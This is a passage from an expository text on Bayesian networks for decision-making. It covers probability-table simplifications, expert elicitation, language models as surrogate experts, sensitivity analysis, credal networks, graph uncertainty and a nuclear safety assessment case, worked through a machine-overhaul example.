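
The drawback of the noisy-OR is that it cannot represent causes that reinforce or block one another, and the causes in the machine example reinforce one another. Suppose we treat wear and the lack of an overhaul as two causes of failure, and choose the leak and the strengths to match three rows of the table: 0.05 for a sound machine that was overhauled, 0.10 for a sound one left alone and 0.30 for a worn one that was overhauled. The noisy-OR then gives 0.34 for a worn machine left alone, where the true figure is 0.60. With the lower figure, an overhaul would appear to make little difference to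 a worn machine, and the manager would leave every machine as it is.

Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures*, call the assumption of separate mechanisms excessively strong. They propose grouping the parents that interact and assuming independence only between groups. For the machine, wear and overhaul would form one group with its four-row table, and eight further causes, such as dirt or a careless operator, would add one strength each. That makes 12 numbers, one more than the plain noisy-OR needs for ten causes, and keeps the 0.60.

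Modellers can also split the parents, which they call divorcing. Two of the parents feed into a new intermediate variable, and only that variable has an arrow to the effect. With four three-state parents and a three-state intermediate, the count falls from 81 to 45, with 18 for the intermediate and 27 for the effect. This works only if the two parents influence the effect solely through their combination. The chest-clinic network described earlier has such an intermediate variable, "tuberculosis or lung cancer", since either disease shows up on an X-ray in the same way.

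Norman Fenton, Martin Neil and a colleague developed ranked nodes for variables with ordered states such as low, medium and high. The method divides a scale from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, one for each state. The expert gives each parent a weight and says how much the effect varies around the weighted average. Suppose the quality of an overhaul depends on the mechanic's skill, with weight 0.7, and on the time available, with weight 0.3. If skill is high and time is low, their interval midpoints are 5/6 and 1/6, so the weighted average is 0.63. With a bell curve of standard deviation 0.1 centred there, the quality is medium with probability 0.63, high with probability 0.37 and almost never low. For four parents, the expert gives only four weights and a spread, but the method assumes that the steps between states are equal and that a strength in one parent can make up for a weakness in another.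 Variants that use a weighted minimum or maximum relax the second assumption.

In their review, Drury and colleagues compared five simplifications on one real table. It gives the probability of anxiety for 24 combinations of sex, depression, hypertension and sleep duration, and it comes from a network built on 205,087 health records of Spanish workers. For each method they searched by computer for the version closest to the full table:

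| Simplification | What it assumes | Numbers needed | Average error per row |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | nothing | 24 | 0 |
| drop one parent | that parent has no effect | 12 | 0.027 |
| split the parents | two parents act through one yes-or-no condition | 8 | 0.021 |
| merge all parents | everything acts through one yes-or-no condition | 2 | 0.053 |
| separate mechanisms | no parent alters another's effect | 9 | 0.023 |
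| grouped mechanisms | parents interact only within groups | 14 | 0.015 |

They rank separate mechanisms ahead of splitting in the text, but splitting scores slightly better in their results and needs one number fewer. The errors are a best case because the search used the correct answers to choose each split. For the two-number version, it chose from more than eight million ways to divide the 24 rows, whereas an expert would have to choose by judgement. Anxiety is also uncommon in this population, so an error of 0.02 can be large relative to the probability it distorts. One table isn't enough to show which method is best in general, but the results show that a sensible split can remove two-thirds of the questions with a modest loss of accuracy.

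### Questioning experts

A mechanic asked for a probability without preparation is likely to give a biased one. Some biases come from the expert's interests, as when a mechanic whose job depends on overhauls overstates their benefits. Others come from mental shortcuts, such as judging an event likely because examples come easily to mind, or starting from an initial figure and adjusting it too little. Renooij divides a careful interview process into five stages: selecting and motivating the expert, training, preparing the questions, recording the answers, and verifying them.

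Neglecting base rates is a particular concern when building a network. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told people that a man came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and added a description that gave no clue to his profession. The median estimate of the probability that he was an engineer was 50%, when it should have been 30%. A mechanic who is asked how likely a rattling machine is to be worn could similarly forget to account for how common wear is. With a causal arrow from wear to rattling, the modeller instead asks how often worn and unworn machines rattle and, separately, how common wear is. The software then combines the answers using Bayes' rule.

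Renooij advises limiting sessions to an hour and, to curb overconfidence, asking for both the chance that a machine fails and the chance that it survives. Many experts, Renooij notes, dislike writing down numbers, which seem more precise than their beliefs, and would rather mark a point on a scale. Renooij also suggests telling experts that there are no right or wrong answers, which may relax them, although inaccurate estimates can still cost the firm money.

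People's calibration, the match between their stated probabilities and the observed frequencies, varies widely with the job. When Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked Harvard students for ranges that should contain the true value 98% of the time, about two in five true values fell outside. Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead found in 1981 that when doctors put the chance of pneumonia at nearly 90%, fewer than a quarter of the patients had it. American weather forecasters, by contrast, are close to calibrated when they predict rain. They make the same kind of forecast every day and learn the result the next day. Renooij also recommends practice with feedback, but warns that many events in a network can't be observed, so the expert may never find out whether a judgement was right.

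### Combining several experts

Different experts know different things, and Renooij puts the best number of experts at around three. The simplest way to combine their probabilities is to average them. Group discussion lets the experts share evidence, but one may dominate or the rest may conform.

Structured methods are designed to keep the benefits of discussion without these drawbacks. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each expert gives a private estimate, discusses the evidence with the others and then privately revises the estimate. The analyst averages the revised estimates. In the Sheffield framework, SHELF, a facilitator guides the group towards a judgement that all members accept. None of these methods reduces the number of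 questions, so Drury and colleagues recommend combining them with a simplified table.

Roger Cooke's method gives better-performing experts more weight. Each expert first answers questions whose answers the analyst already knows, giving a low, a middle and a high value for each quantity. The true value should have a 90% chance of falling between the low and high values. The analyst scores experts on how well their ranges match the known answers and on how narrow the ranges are, then multiplies the two scores to get a weight. Experts whose first score is below a cut-off get no weight. If one mechanic has a weight of 0.8 and puts the failure risk of a worn, untreated machine at 0.6, and another has a weight of 0.2 and puts it at 0.3, the weighted estimate is 0.54, compared with 0.45 for a plain average.

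In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the weights on 33 studies, with questions that had not been used to set them. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the studies on a score that combines accuracy and narrowness. Most of the gain came from narrower ranges, since the equally weighted combination was better calibrated. The method also needs test questions that resemble the real ones. The firm could use old machines that it has since taken apart, but a company planning its first factory would have nothing comparable.

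### Language models as experts

A language model can answer thousands of these questions in an hour for a few dollars, and since 2024 researchers have tested whether models can replace experts in building the graph and filling in the tables. The tests below used models from 2024 and 2025 that newer ones have surpassed, so their scores are a poor guide to current models' abilities. The weaknesses in the test designs would affect the results for any model.

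Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, gave models the graphs of 80 published networks, with descriptions of the variables, and asked for every table entry. They scored the answers by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and large for confident mistakes. If the true probability is 0.60, an answer of 0.50 scores 0.02 and an answer of 0.05 scores 1.14. Most models did better than a uniform guess, which gives every state the same probability. Two models built for long reasoning, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did worse than their ordinary counterparts. Asking about one state at a time usually worked better than asking for a whole row.

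The answers were more useful as a starting point for small samples. Nafar and colleagues treat a model's probability *q* as if it came from α imaginary observations, and add the real ones:

$$p = \frac{\alpha q + \text{cases with the outcome}}{\alpha + \text{all cases}}$$

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4 that a worn machine fails if left alone, and α is 10. If 12 of 20 such machines in the log failed, the estimate is (4 + 12) / 30 = 0.53. Combining the model's answers with as few as three samples gave better tables than 30 samples alone. With 10,000 samples, the data alone gave better tables than the combination. In nine classification tasks with ten training examples and graphs learned from data, adding the model's answers raised the average score from 0.63 to 0.70, where 1 is perfect.

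These samples came from the published networks, so they had none of the gaps and biases of real records. The models may also have seen these public networks in training, as Nafar and colleagues acknowledge. A good score shows agreement with a published table, which may itself be an expert's guess. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) uses a better standard, computing its reference probabilities from a large American health survey and keeping only combinations with at least 100 respondents.

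*Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model can draw a whole graph in one go from the names, descriptions and distributions of the variables. It counts as errors the arrows that someone would have to add, remove or reverse to get the published graph, ignoring directions that data could not settle. OpenAI's o3 drew Asia, an eight-variable chest-clinic network, without errors. It averaged 41.8 errors on the larger Alarm, a patient-monitoring network with 46 arrows, and 76.8 on Hailfinder, a weather network with 66 arrows. An empty graph would have 46 and 66 errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro made only 14.2 errors on Alarm, so the choice of model matters a great deal.

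Asia has appeared in textbooks since the 1980s, so a perfect score may only show that the model had memorised it. Zhang and colleagues tried to rule this out by giving the model only the variable names. Errors on Hailfinder rose from 76.8 to 118.7, which they take as evidence that the model had been reasoning from the descriptions. But the descriptions could also have helped it recall a network it had partly memorised, and it still drew Asia perfectly from the names alone. Three more recently published networks are a fairer test. On two of them, o3 made more errors than standard algorithms that had 100 data samples (15.2 against 13.0, and 45.0 against 29.0). On the third it made about half as many. A combined method, in which a model chose among changes that the data supported, did best on two of the three.

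*Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) compares a language model with a simulated expert as advisers to a graph-learning program. The language model gave better answers on Asia and two other networks and worse ones on Alarm and a network called Property. On Asia with the largest sample, the program advised by the language model found every true arrow, but nearly a third of the arrows it drew were wrong.

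The sleep study by Shaposhnyk and colleagues has no published graph to compare with. GPT-4o proposed 12 causal links, and Claude confirmed 10 of them. The models also suggested common causes missing from the data, such as depression and income, which is useful and takes little effort. But the main evidence for the resulting network is that its probabilities were less spread out on average, with an entropy of 1.42 compared with 1.48 for a human-drawn graph. Lower entropy means that a network's probabilities are more definite, but it doesn't show that they are correct.

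### A survey of simulated customers

Rahul and Chowdhury use a language model to help decide how a provider of Ayurvedic medicine in India could persuade more people with diabetes to consult its doctors. They took a graph of eight variables from psychological theory. The graph needs 99 numbers, 54 of them for the customer's intention to see an Ayurvedic doctor, which has four parents. Gemini 2.5 Flash invented 100 customers, such as a housewife from Uttar Pradesh and a software engineer from Bengaluru, and answered every question once in the role of each. For each table entry, they dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers and averaged the rest. The survey took 8,601 calls and two hours, and cost about six dollars.

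A hundred personas played by one model are not equivalent to a hundred experts, because averaging their answers removes random variation but not any error about Indian patients that the model makes in every role.

Rahul and Chowdhury then drew 100,000 artificial customers from the finished network and re-estimated all the tables from them, a step they describe as refinement. This step can add only sampling noise, not outside evidence, because the artificial customers follow the same tables it is supposed to improve. One entry in the final tables, for customers with a poor attitude, low health consciousness, high confidence and strong social pressure, is 0.2632, or 5/19. The network's probabilities imply that only about 14 of the 100,000 customers would fit that description, so the figure, which replaced an average of 80 answers, probably rests on 19 artificial customers.

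The conclusions also fit the tables poorly. Rahul and Chowdhury recommend building customers' confidence and changing social norms together, which raises the probability of a strong intention from 0.53 to about 0.69. They report that a favourable attitude alone does not raise it. But applying the truncated product to their printed tables shows that setting attitude to favourable raises the probability to about 0.90, more than twice the gain from the recommended combination. A provider that followed the text would overlook the variable with the largest effect in the model.

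As validation, Rahul and Chowdhury point out that the network agrees with seven of eleven predictions from psychological theory. The language model was presumably trained on that theory, so the agreement is weak evidence about customers. They acknowledge that they have not tested the network against real behaviour and suggest a human survey as the next step. Until someone runs one, the 99 numbers are best treated as a first draft, which is roughly how Rahul and Chowdhury describe them.

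### Trying the model on known cases

Pfautz and colleagues recommend working through cases with the experts as soon as a draft exists, while their time is still available. The machine network, for instance, gives a 96% probability that a machine was worn if it failed after the mechanics had overhauled it. If the mechanics think this is far too high, they may have misjudged a table entry, or the network may have correctly combined their judgements into a result they didn't expect. Pfautz and colleagues found that experts trusted a model less when its results were correct but unintuitive, so the modeller should be able to explain where the 96% comes from.

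Agreement with the experts shows that the network represents their beliefs. To find out whether those beliefs are right, the firm needs to check the network against machines that it has taken apart to establish their condition and did not use to set the numbers. A modeller who adjusts a table until it reproduces 50 old cases can no longer use those cases to test it.

Some mistakes are easier to find this way than others. Among 30 worn machines that the mechanics left alone, the noisy-OR predicts about 10 failures and the correct table 18, a gap too large to be due to chance. But only one machine in ten was both worn and left alone, so the firm would need a log of about 300 machines to find those 30.

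## How far can the answer be trusted when expert knowledge is thin?

Few firms have 300 old machines to test their tables on, so managers often act on numbers and arrows that nobody has checked. Suppose the firm's mechanics are the only source. They may know only roughly how often worn machines fail. They may never have seen some combination in the table, such as a worn machine that nobody overhauled. They may have forgotten a variable that influences both overhauls and failures, or drawn an arrow the wrong way round. More careful estimates reduce the imprecision, but they can't fill a gap in the mechanics' experience or correct a wrong graph.

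### Which numbers could change the decision

Imprecise numbers are the easiest problem to examine. In a sensitivity analysis, the manager varies an entry and checks whether the best option changes. Take the failure probability of worn machines that get an overhaul, which the table puts at 0.30. If we call it x and keep everything else as it is, overhauling costs 10 + 100 × (0.5x + 0.5 × 0.05) = 12.5 + 50x thousand euros, and leaving the machine costs 35. Overhauling therefore stays cheaper as long as x is below 0.45. We can find the limits for the other entries in the same way:

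| Table entry | Value | Overhauling stays cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| machine is worn | 0.50 | above 0.20 |
| failure if worn and overhauled | 0.30 | below 0.45 |
| failure if worn and left | 0.60 | above 0.45 |
| failure if sound and overhauled | 0.05 | below 0.20 |
| failure if sound and left | 0.10 | at any value |

The manager needs to know whether x could be 0.45, which the mechanics can probably tell her. The difference between 0.30 and 0.35 doesn't affect her decision. She also doesn't need to ask how often sound machines fail when left alone, because leaving machines alone would cost 30 on average even if the sound ones never failed.

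These limits hold for one error at a time. If x were 0.40 and worn machines left alone failed with probability 0.52, both entries would be on the safe side of their limits, but overhauling would cost 32.5 and leaving the machine alone would cost 31. The 2004 paper *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks* (Chan and Darwiche, 2012) shows how to find the combined change to several entries that produces a given answer while disturbing the network least. Combined errors are likely when one person supplies all the numbers. A mechanic who believes in overhauls may understate failures after an overhaul and overstate failures without one.

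### Small errors with large effects

In the manager's calculation, errors in the inputs lead to smaller errors in the answer. If P(worn) is off by 0.1, the failure probability of a machine left alone is off by only 0.05, because the failure probabilities of worn and sound machines left alone differ by 0.5. *The diameter of a stochastic matrix* (2025) recommends bounds based on such differences, which statisticians call total variation distances.

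Small errors in a network's probabilities can grow when it is used to infer causes from evidence. *When do Numbers Really Matter?* (Chan and Darwiche, 2011; originally published in 2002) gives an example with six variables about a building's fire alarm. Somebody reports that people are leaving, but there is no smoke. Given this evidence, the probability that someone tampered with the alarm is 0.50. Raising the prior probability of tampering from 0.02 to 0.036 increases this to 0.65, and so does lowering the probability of a false report from 0.01 to 0.0047. An expert could hardly tell 0.02 from 0.036, or 0.01 from 0.0047.

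Chan and Darwiche proved a limit on such effects. Let O be the odds of an event, its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and let O′ be the odds after someone changes a table entry. For an entry P(x | u) of a two-state variable and an answer P(y | e),

$$|\ln O'(y \mid e) - \ln O(y \mid e)| \le |\ln O'(x \mid u) - \ln O(x \mid u)|$$

In any network, the odds of the answer can't change by a larger factor than the odds of the entry. If an entry of 0.01 should be 0.02, its odds roughly double, and an answer of 0.50 can move as far as 0.67. If an entry of 0.50 should be 0.51, the same answer can move only to 0.51. A small error in an entry can therefore matter most when the entry is close to 0 or 1 and the answer is near 0.5. An answer close to 0 or 1 barely moves in absolute terms when its odds double.

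The same calculation can also start from an answer the expert finds implausible and identify the entries that could be responsible. With smoke but no report of people leaving, the alarm network gives fire a probability of 0.25, and Chan and Darwiche thought it should be at least 0.5. Their software found five single changes that would raise it that far. Three were absurd, such as an 80% prior chance of tampering. The other two were raising the prior probability of fire from 0.01 to 0.03 and lowering the probability of smoke without fire from 0.01 to 0.003. The expert then knows which numbers to look up, but changing an entry to get the expected answer adds no evidence that the answer is right.

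### Experiments with deliberate errors

Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (2013) tested how much imprecise tables matter in practice in *Why Is Diagnosis Using Belief Networks Insensitive to Imprecision In Probabilities?*, a paper from 1996. They extracted three smaller networks from a large medical network. These had 42, 146 and 245 variables and were for diagnosing two, three and four diseases of the liver and bile ducts. They simulated patients from the full network, so they knew which diseases each patient had, and revealed the findings in five stages, from the first complaints to biopsies.

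They then corrupted the tables by multiplying the odds of each entry by a random factor. At the lowest of their three noise levels, a typical error multiplied or divided the odds by ten, turning a probability of 0.8 into 0.98 or 0.29. They made ten corrupted versions for each combination of noise level and entry type (links from diseases to findings, leaks and prior probabilities). For each version, they measured the average probability the network assigned to the true state of each disease.

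*The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities*, by Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues, found that large errors in the probabilities reduced performance surprisingly little. Errors in the link probabilities did the most damage. Henrion and colleagues concluded that getting the variables and their relationships right is much more important than precise numbers.

One reason for the result is that patients with many findings have probabilities near 0 or 1, where Chan and Darwiche's bound allows little change. Another is that errors can cancel out in the measure, which is the average probability assigned to the truth. Suppose 70% of a group of patients have a disease. A system that assigns every patient a probability of 0.7 scores 0.58, and so does a system that assigns 1 to a random half of them and 0.4 to the rest.

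Errors can harm a decision even when they don't lower the average probability given to the truth. With this measure, then, it doesn't follow that errors which don't harm the diagnosis shouldn't harm the decision either, as Henrion and colleagues argue. Suppose a forecaster knows that half the machines are worn, but rates each one 0.9 or 0.1 at random instead of 0.5. The average probability given to the truth is 0.5 either way. But the manager leaves every machine rated 0.1, which costs 35 instead of 27.5, so the errors cost her 3.75 per machine on average.

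Oniśko and Druzdzel (2024), in *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters*, used a stricter measure, the percentage of real patients whom a network diagnoses correctly. Their main network, Hepar II, has 70 variables and covers 11 liver diseases, and they tested it on 699 patient records. They also learned seven smaller networks from public medical data sets. For each patient, they set the network's probability tables from the other patients' records, added noise to the tables, and recorded whether the network's diagnosis was right.

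In a repeat of the 1996 measurement on Hepar II, the average probability of the true disease even rose as the errors grew. But the errors changed which disease ranked as most likely for individual patients. On the stricter measure, accuracy fell in all eight networks as the errors grew. Small errors, which typically multiplied or divided the odds by less than about 1.6, had little effect. An earlier study by the same researchers, which rounded the tables, also found little loss.

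Oniśko and Druzdzel also tested biased errors. Overconfident tables, which push probabilities towards 0 and 1, did the least harm, and underconfident ones did the most. Exaggeration often leaves the ranking of diseases unchanged, so the most likely one can still be chosen correctly. The result is less reassuring for the manager, who compares the probability of wear with 0.2. If an overconfident expert gave 0.1 when the true probability was 0.3, the manager would wrongly leave the machine alone.

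Both studies measure how much worse a corrupted copy performs than the original network, which they take as the truth, so neither shows how good the original was. Both also concern diagnosis, where many findings can make up for a poor entry. Henrion and colleagues warn that predictions may be more sensitive to errors, and the manager's calculation is a prediction. If an error multiplied the odds by 1.6, the entry of 0.30 for worn, overhauled machines would become about 0.41, still below the limit of 0.45. If an error tripled the odds, the entry would become 0.56, and she should then leave the machine.

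### Rows without records

Sometimes the data provide no estimate at all. If the mechanics always overhauled worn machines, the row for worn machines left alone would be empty, however long the log. Rohmer (2020) notes in *Uncertainties in conditional probability tables of discrete Bayesian Belief Networks*, a review of ten years of research, that entries cannot be estimated from frequencies when there are no cases to count.

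A common remedy is to add imagined cases that express an expert's belief. If the expert has no belief to express, a program may start every row with one imagined failure and one imagined survival, which gives the empty row a failure probability of 0.5. Leaving a machine would then cost 30 on average and overhauling it 27.5, so the manager would order overhauls. But below 0.45 the manager would leave the machine alone, so the decision would depend on the program's default setting and not on evidence about the machines.

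Experts can often say which of two probabilities is larger even when they can't put a number on either. Rohmer reports a test on twelve public networks in which imagined cases gave better tables than small samples alone. Adding such orderings improved the tables further, even when some of the orderings were wrong. The mechanics would surely agree that a worn machine fails at least as often without an overhaul as with one, so the missing entry is at least 0.30. The cost of leaving a machine is then between 20 and 55. That range still includes 27.5, so it doesn't settle the decision. The manager has to find someone who has seen worn machines run without an overhaul, perhaps the manufacturer, or leave some worn machines alone and see what happens. If the original table is right, each machine left alone would cost her 20 more on average.

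### One worn machine in two, or a hundred in two hundred

The network's P(worn) = 0.5 could come from two dismantled machines, one of them worn, or from 200, of which 100 were worn. The table is the same in both cases, and so is everything the manager calculates from it.

To see the difference, we need a probability distribution over the true rate of wear. Suppose that before any inspection she considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After one worn machine in two, the density of the rate r is 6r(1 − r), and the probability that it exceeds the threshold of 0.2 is

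$$1 - \int_0^{0.2} 6r(1-r)\,dr = 1 - 0.104 \approx 0.90$$

After 100 in 200, it is practically 1. New evidence also affects the two cases differently. If the next seven machines were all sound, the first estimate would fall from 0.50 to 0.18, and she should stop ordering overhauls. The second estimate would fall below 0.2 only after more than 300 sound machines in a row.

John Maynard Keynes called this second dimension the weight of evidence in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). New evidence can raise or lower a probability, but it always adds weight. Keynes was unsure how weight should affect a decision. For the manager, it affects the value of learning more. If only two machines have been inspected, learning the true rate of wear would save her 180 euros per machine on average, because there is a 10% chance that she should be leaving them alone. If 200 have been inspected, it would save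 almost nothing. *An Implementation of a Method for Computing the Uncertainty in Inferred Probabilities* (2013) recommends that software report how uncertain each probability is, so that the user can decide whether to gather more information.

Many people think weight should affect the choice itself. Daniel Ellsberg described two urns in 1961. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 balls, red and black in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this preference. Preferring the first urn when red wins implies that red has a probability below 0.5 in the second, and preferring it when black wins implies the same for black, but the two probabilities must sum to 1.

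Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin gave a similar example in 1982, in *Unreliable Probabilities, Risk Taking, and Decision Making*. Miss Julie is invited to bet on three tennis matches. She knows both players in the first match well and thinks them evenly matched. She knows nothing about the players in the second. In the third, she knows that one player is far better but not which one. She would give each player a probability of 0.5 in all three matches, but for very different reasons. Gärdenfors and Sahlin proposed that a decision-maker should keep every probability distribution that is reliable enough given what she knows, and choose the option whose worst expected result across those distributions is best.

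### Deciding with ranges

Suppose the mechanics will only say that between 10% and 60% of the machines are worn. The expected cost is then between 17.5 and 30 for overhauling a machine and between 15 and 40 for leaving it alone. Under Gärdenfors and Sahlin's worst-case rule, overhauling is the better choice because its highest expected cost is 30, compared with 40 for leaving the machine alone.

Another rule minimises regret, which is the extra cost of an option compared with the best one at the same rate of wear. If 10% are worn, overhauling costs 2.5 more than leaving. If 60% are worn, leaving costs 10 more than overhauling. The largest regret is smaller for overhauling, so this rule chooses it too. But the rules part ways if the price of an overhaul rises from 10 to 15:

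| Price of an overhaul | Option | Range of expected cost | Worst expected cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | overhaul | 17.5 to 30 | 30 | 2.5 |
| 10 | leave | 15 to 40 | 40 | 10 |
| 15 | overhaul | 22.5 to 35 | 35 | 7.5 |
| 15 | leave | 15 to 40 | 40 | 5 |

At the higher price, the worst-case rule still chooses the overhaul and the least-regret rule chooses to leave the machine. Both options cost most when wear is most common, so using the worst-case rule amounts to assuming that 60% of the machines are worn, however much the mechanics doubt that figure. The least-regret rule has a different weakness: its choice can change because of an option that nobody takes. Suppose the firm could also refurbish any machine for 16, restoring it to sound condition, for a total expected cost of 26. At an overhaul price of 15, the largest regrets become 9 for overhauling, 14 for leaving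 and 11 for refurbishing, so the manager would now overhaul the machine instead of leaving it.

A credal network is a Bayesian network whose tables hold ranges of probabilities (or, more generally, sets of distributions), so it gives a lower and an upper bound for each answer. For a prediction like the manager's, the bounds always occur at the ends of the ranges. If all five numbers were ranges, she could find the bounds by checking 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations of those ends. The count doubles with each additional range, so large credal networks need more efficient methods or approximations.

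Comparing the cost ranges of two options can be misleading. If between 30% and 60% of the machines were worn, overhauling would cost 22.5 to 30 and not overhauling would cost 25 to 40. These ranges overlap, but overhauling is cheaper whenever more than 20% of the machines are worn, so it is cheaper across the whole range. The manager should therefore calculate the range of the difference in cost, which runs from 2.5 to 10 in favour of overhauling. With the mechanics' original range of 10% to 60%, the difference runs from −2.5 to 10, so either option could be cheaper.

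An inspection can settle whether to overhaul the machine, even when the mechanics can give only a range for the share of worn machines in the fleet. The inspection described earlier reports wear in 90% of worn machines and 20% of sound ones. After a report of wear, the probability that the machine is worn is between 0.33 and 0.87, so she should overhaul it. After a clean report, it is between 0.01 and 0.16, so she should leave it. For every share in the mechanics' range, this plan is the best use of the report and the inspection is worth at least 400 euros. She can therefore order it at any lower price without settling on one share.

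### Is a single probability enough?

Bayesians reply that she can decide without ranges. The expected cost of each option is linear in the rate of wear, so only her average estimate of the rate matters. If she considers every rate between 10% and 60% equally likely, the average is 35%, and overhauling has the lower expected cost, at 23.75 against 27.5 for not overhauling. Her uncertainty about the rate affects how much she should pay for an inspection, but a distribution over rates already captures that uncertainty. Averaging is also correct with several uncertain entries, as long as learning one would not change her estimate of another.

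Howard Raiffa's answer to Ellsberg's urns was that someone offered a bet on the unknown urn can toss a coin to choose the colour, which gives exactly a 50% chance of winning whatever the mixture. Bayesians add that the ends of a range are as hard to justify as a single number, because it is hard to explain why the lower end should be 10% and not 8%.

Defenders of ranges answer that the single number often doesn't reflect what the expert believes. If the mechanics have no view about which rates between 10% and 60% are more likely, the 0.35 comes from the manager's decision to spread the probability evenly, and a different spread could lead to a different choice.

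For a large firm deciding about one machine, the Bayesian argument seems right, because the manager has to choose something and averaging lets her use everything she knows. The range is still worth reporting, so that the finance director can see that the recommendation depends on a judgement others might make differently. The range matters more when one estimate applies to many machines. With 200 machines, the yearly cost of overhauling them all would average between 3.5 and 6 million euros depending on the rate of wear, and an error in the estimated rate would not cancel out across the fleet, because every machine has the same rate. A small firm that 6 million would bankrupt needs the whole distribution over rates, not just the average.

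### When the graph is in doubt

All these calculations assume that the arrows are right. If the consultant is right that overhauls cause wear, overhauling costs 35 thousand euros and leaving 20, instead of 27.5 and 35. A manager who can't tell which graph is right can average over them. If q is her probability for the original graph, then

$$EC(\text{overhaul}) = 27.5q + 35(1-q) \qquad EC(\text{leave}) = 35q + 20(1-q)$$

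and overhauling is cheaper if q is above two thirds. If q is 0.8, overhauling costs 29 and leaving 32. If she knew which graph was right, she would pay 26 on average, so an experiment that settled the question would be worth up to 3 per machine.

*Bayesian Model Averaging for Data Driven Decision Making* (Papamichalis, Ray and colleagues, 2021) develops this idea for firms that can't experiment. Its example is a company choosing which app improvement to make, such as faster start-up or lower battery use, when each is too expensive to build just to test it. The method generates many causal graphs from the data and the manager's prior knowledge and weights each by its probability. It then calculates the average effect of each intervention and its risk.

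Data can change the relative weights of two graphs only if one fits the data better than the other. The firm's log fits the original graph and the consultant's equally well, so q stays at the value the manager set by judgement.

Averaging also assumes that one of the candidate graphs is right. Suppose the log doesn't record wear, and the manager considers only two graphs, one with an arrow from overhauls to failure and one with no link between them. With 10,000 machines in the log, practically all the weight goes to the graph with the arrow, which makes overhauls look harmful because it relies on the raw failure rates. Even under the graph without the arrow, leaving the machine alone is better, since an overhaul would cost money and do nothing. The manager is therefore nearly certain that she should skip the overhauls, and she pays 7.5 more per machine than she needs to. As Papamichalis and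 colleagues explain, when the true model is missing, the average converges on the candidate closest to the data, which can still give the wrong effect of an intervention.

Adding candidate graphs helps only if someone thinks of the right one. Learning the graph from data by testing which variables are independent is also fragile. Harviainen, Parviainen and Sharma (2026), in *Learning Bayesian and Markov Networks with an Unreliable Oracle*, prove that if even one test may give a wrong answer, no method can always recover a Bayesian network's graph from the results.

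The manager can still ask how strong a missing common cause would have to be to change her decision. Suppose the log does record wear, but she worries that it leaves out careless operators. Overhauls appear to lower the risk of failure by 17.5 percentage points, and they are worth their price if the true figure is above 10, so the missing cause would have to account for at least 7.5 points. If careless operators add 30 points to a machine's risk, they would have to be at least 25 points more common among machines left alone than among overhauled machines in the same condition. The mechanics may not know how common careless operators are, but they can probably say whether a difference that large is plausible.

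### A nuclear safety case

Researchers at City University in London met most of these difficulties at once when they built a network for licensing the computer systems that detect when a nuclear reactor leaves its safe limits and shut it down. An independent assessor, working for the safety authority, recommends whether to approve such a system. *Bayesian Belief Network Model for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems* (Fenton, Littlewood and colleagues, 1997) describes the network, which was meant to make the assessor's reasoning explicit. It covers only the early stage of development, up to the document that specifies the computer system.

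In *Examination of Bayesian Belief Network for Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems*, Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues (1998) filled in the probability tables for a network of 28 variables. An assessor would normally observe 15 of these, such as the designers' reputation and the number of unresolved issues. The hardest table was for the performance of the design process, a variable with three states and five parents. The table has 108 rows and needs 216 numbers, and there was little data to estimate them from.

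The expert ranked the parents by influence and gave probabilities for the 27 combinations of the top three: the quality of the requirements, the designers' past competence and the complexity of the problem. The probabilities assumed that the other two parents, project resources and the benefit of following design guidelines, were favourable. For unfavourable cases, a formula moved a fraction of the probability of "OK" and "good" to "unsatisfactory". The fraction was 0.3 for designers of average competence, a moderately complex problem and inadequate resources, so a row with 0.2 for unsatisfactory, 0.3 for OK and 0.5 for good would become 0.44, 0.21 and 0.35. The formula was based on rules that the expert accepted, such as that resources matter more when the problem is complex. Littlewood and colleagues call their choice of how to shift the probabilities somewhat arbitrary.

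They then entered 15 sets of evidence, ordered roughly from worst to best. From the worst set to the second worst, the manufacturer's verification and the designers' track record both improved, yet the probability that the specification was "awful" rose from 15% to 46%. This might be a mistake in a table. It might also be reasonable, since "awful" means the problems are plain to see, whereas "unsatisfactory" means there may be problems that are hard to identify. Such surprises give the expert something specific to check.

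In another case, two superficial reports and two average ones led the network to assign a probability of 1 to poor requirements. Littlewood and colleagues attribute this to zeros they had entered in several probability tables on the first pass. No later evidence can change a zero, so an expert should enter one only for something impossible.

They also varied one of the formula's fractions. In one case, by their printed figures, moving it from 0 to 1 raises the probability of an unsatisfactory design process from 26% to 35%, so the fraction needs little more work. But this check doesn't cover the 27 rows the expert supplied directly, or the form of the formula.

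The results appear to seven decimal places, but Littlewood and colleagues doubt that experts hold beliefs nearly that precise. They suspect that each expert would have accepted many other sets of numbers. When experts can agree only on something coarse, such as that better designers make a good result more likely, Littlewood and colleagues suggest filling in the rest of the table to give the most pessimistic prediction compatible with that belief, which is close to the worst-case rule for ranges. They also worry about "tunnel vision", in which assessors overlook important evidence because the network has no variable for it.

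The network's developers did not test it against the safety record of real systems, and they present it as a first version. It gives assessors a safety argument that they can inspect and criticise, which is valuable when the alternative is an unwritten judgement. With the best set of evidence, the network gives "good" or "wonderful" a probability of 87%, but that figure is not a good reason to license a reactor's protection system.

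### When not to recommend

A network can be worth building and still be a poor basis for a recommendation. The following signs should stop the manager from presenting its best option as her advice:

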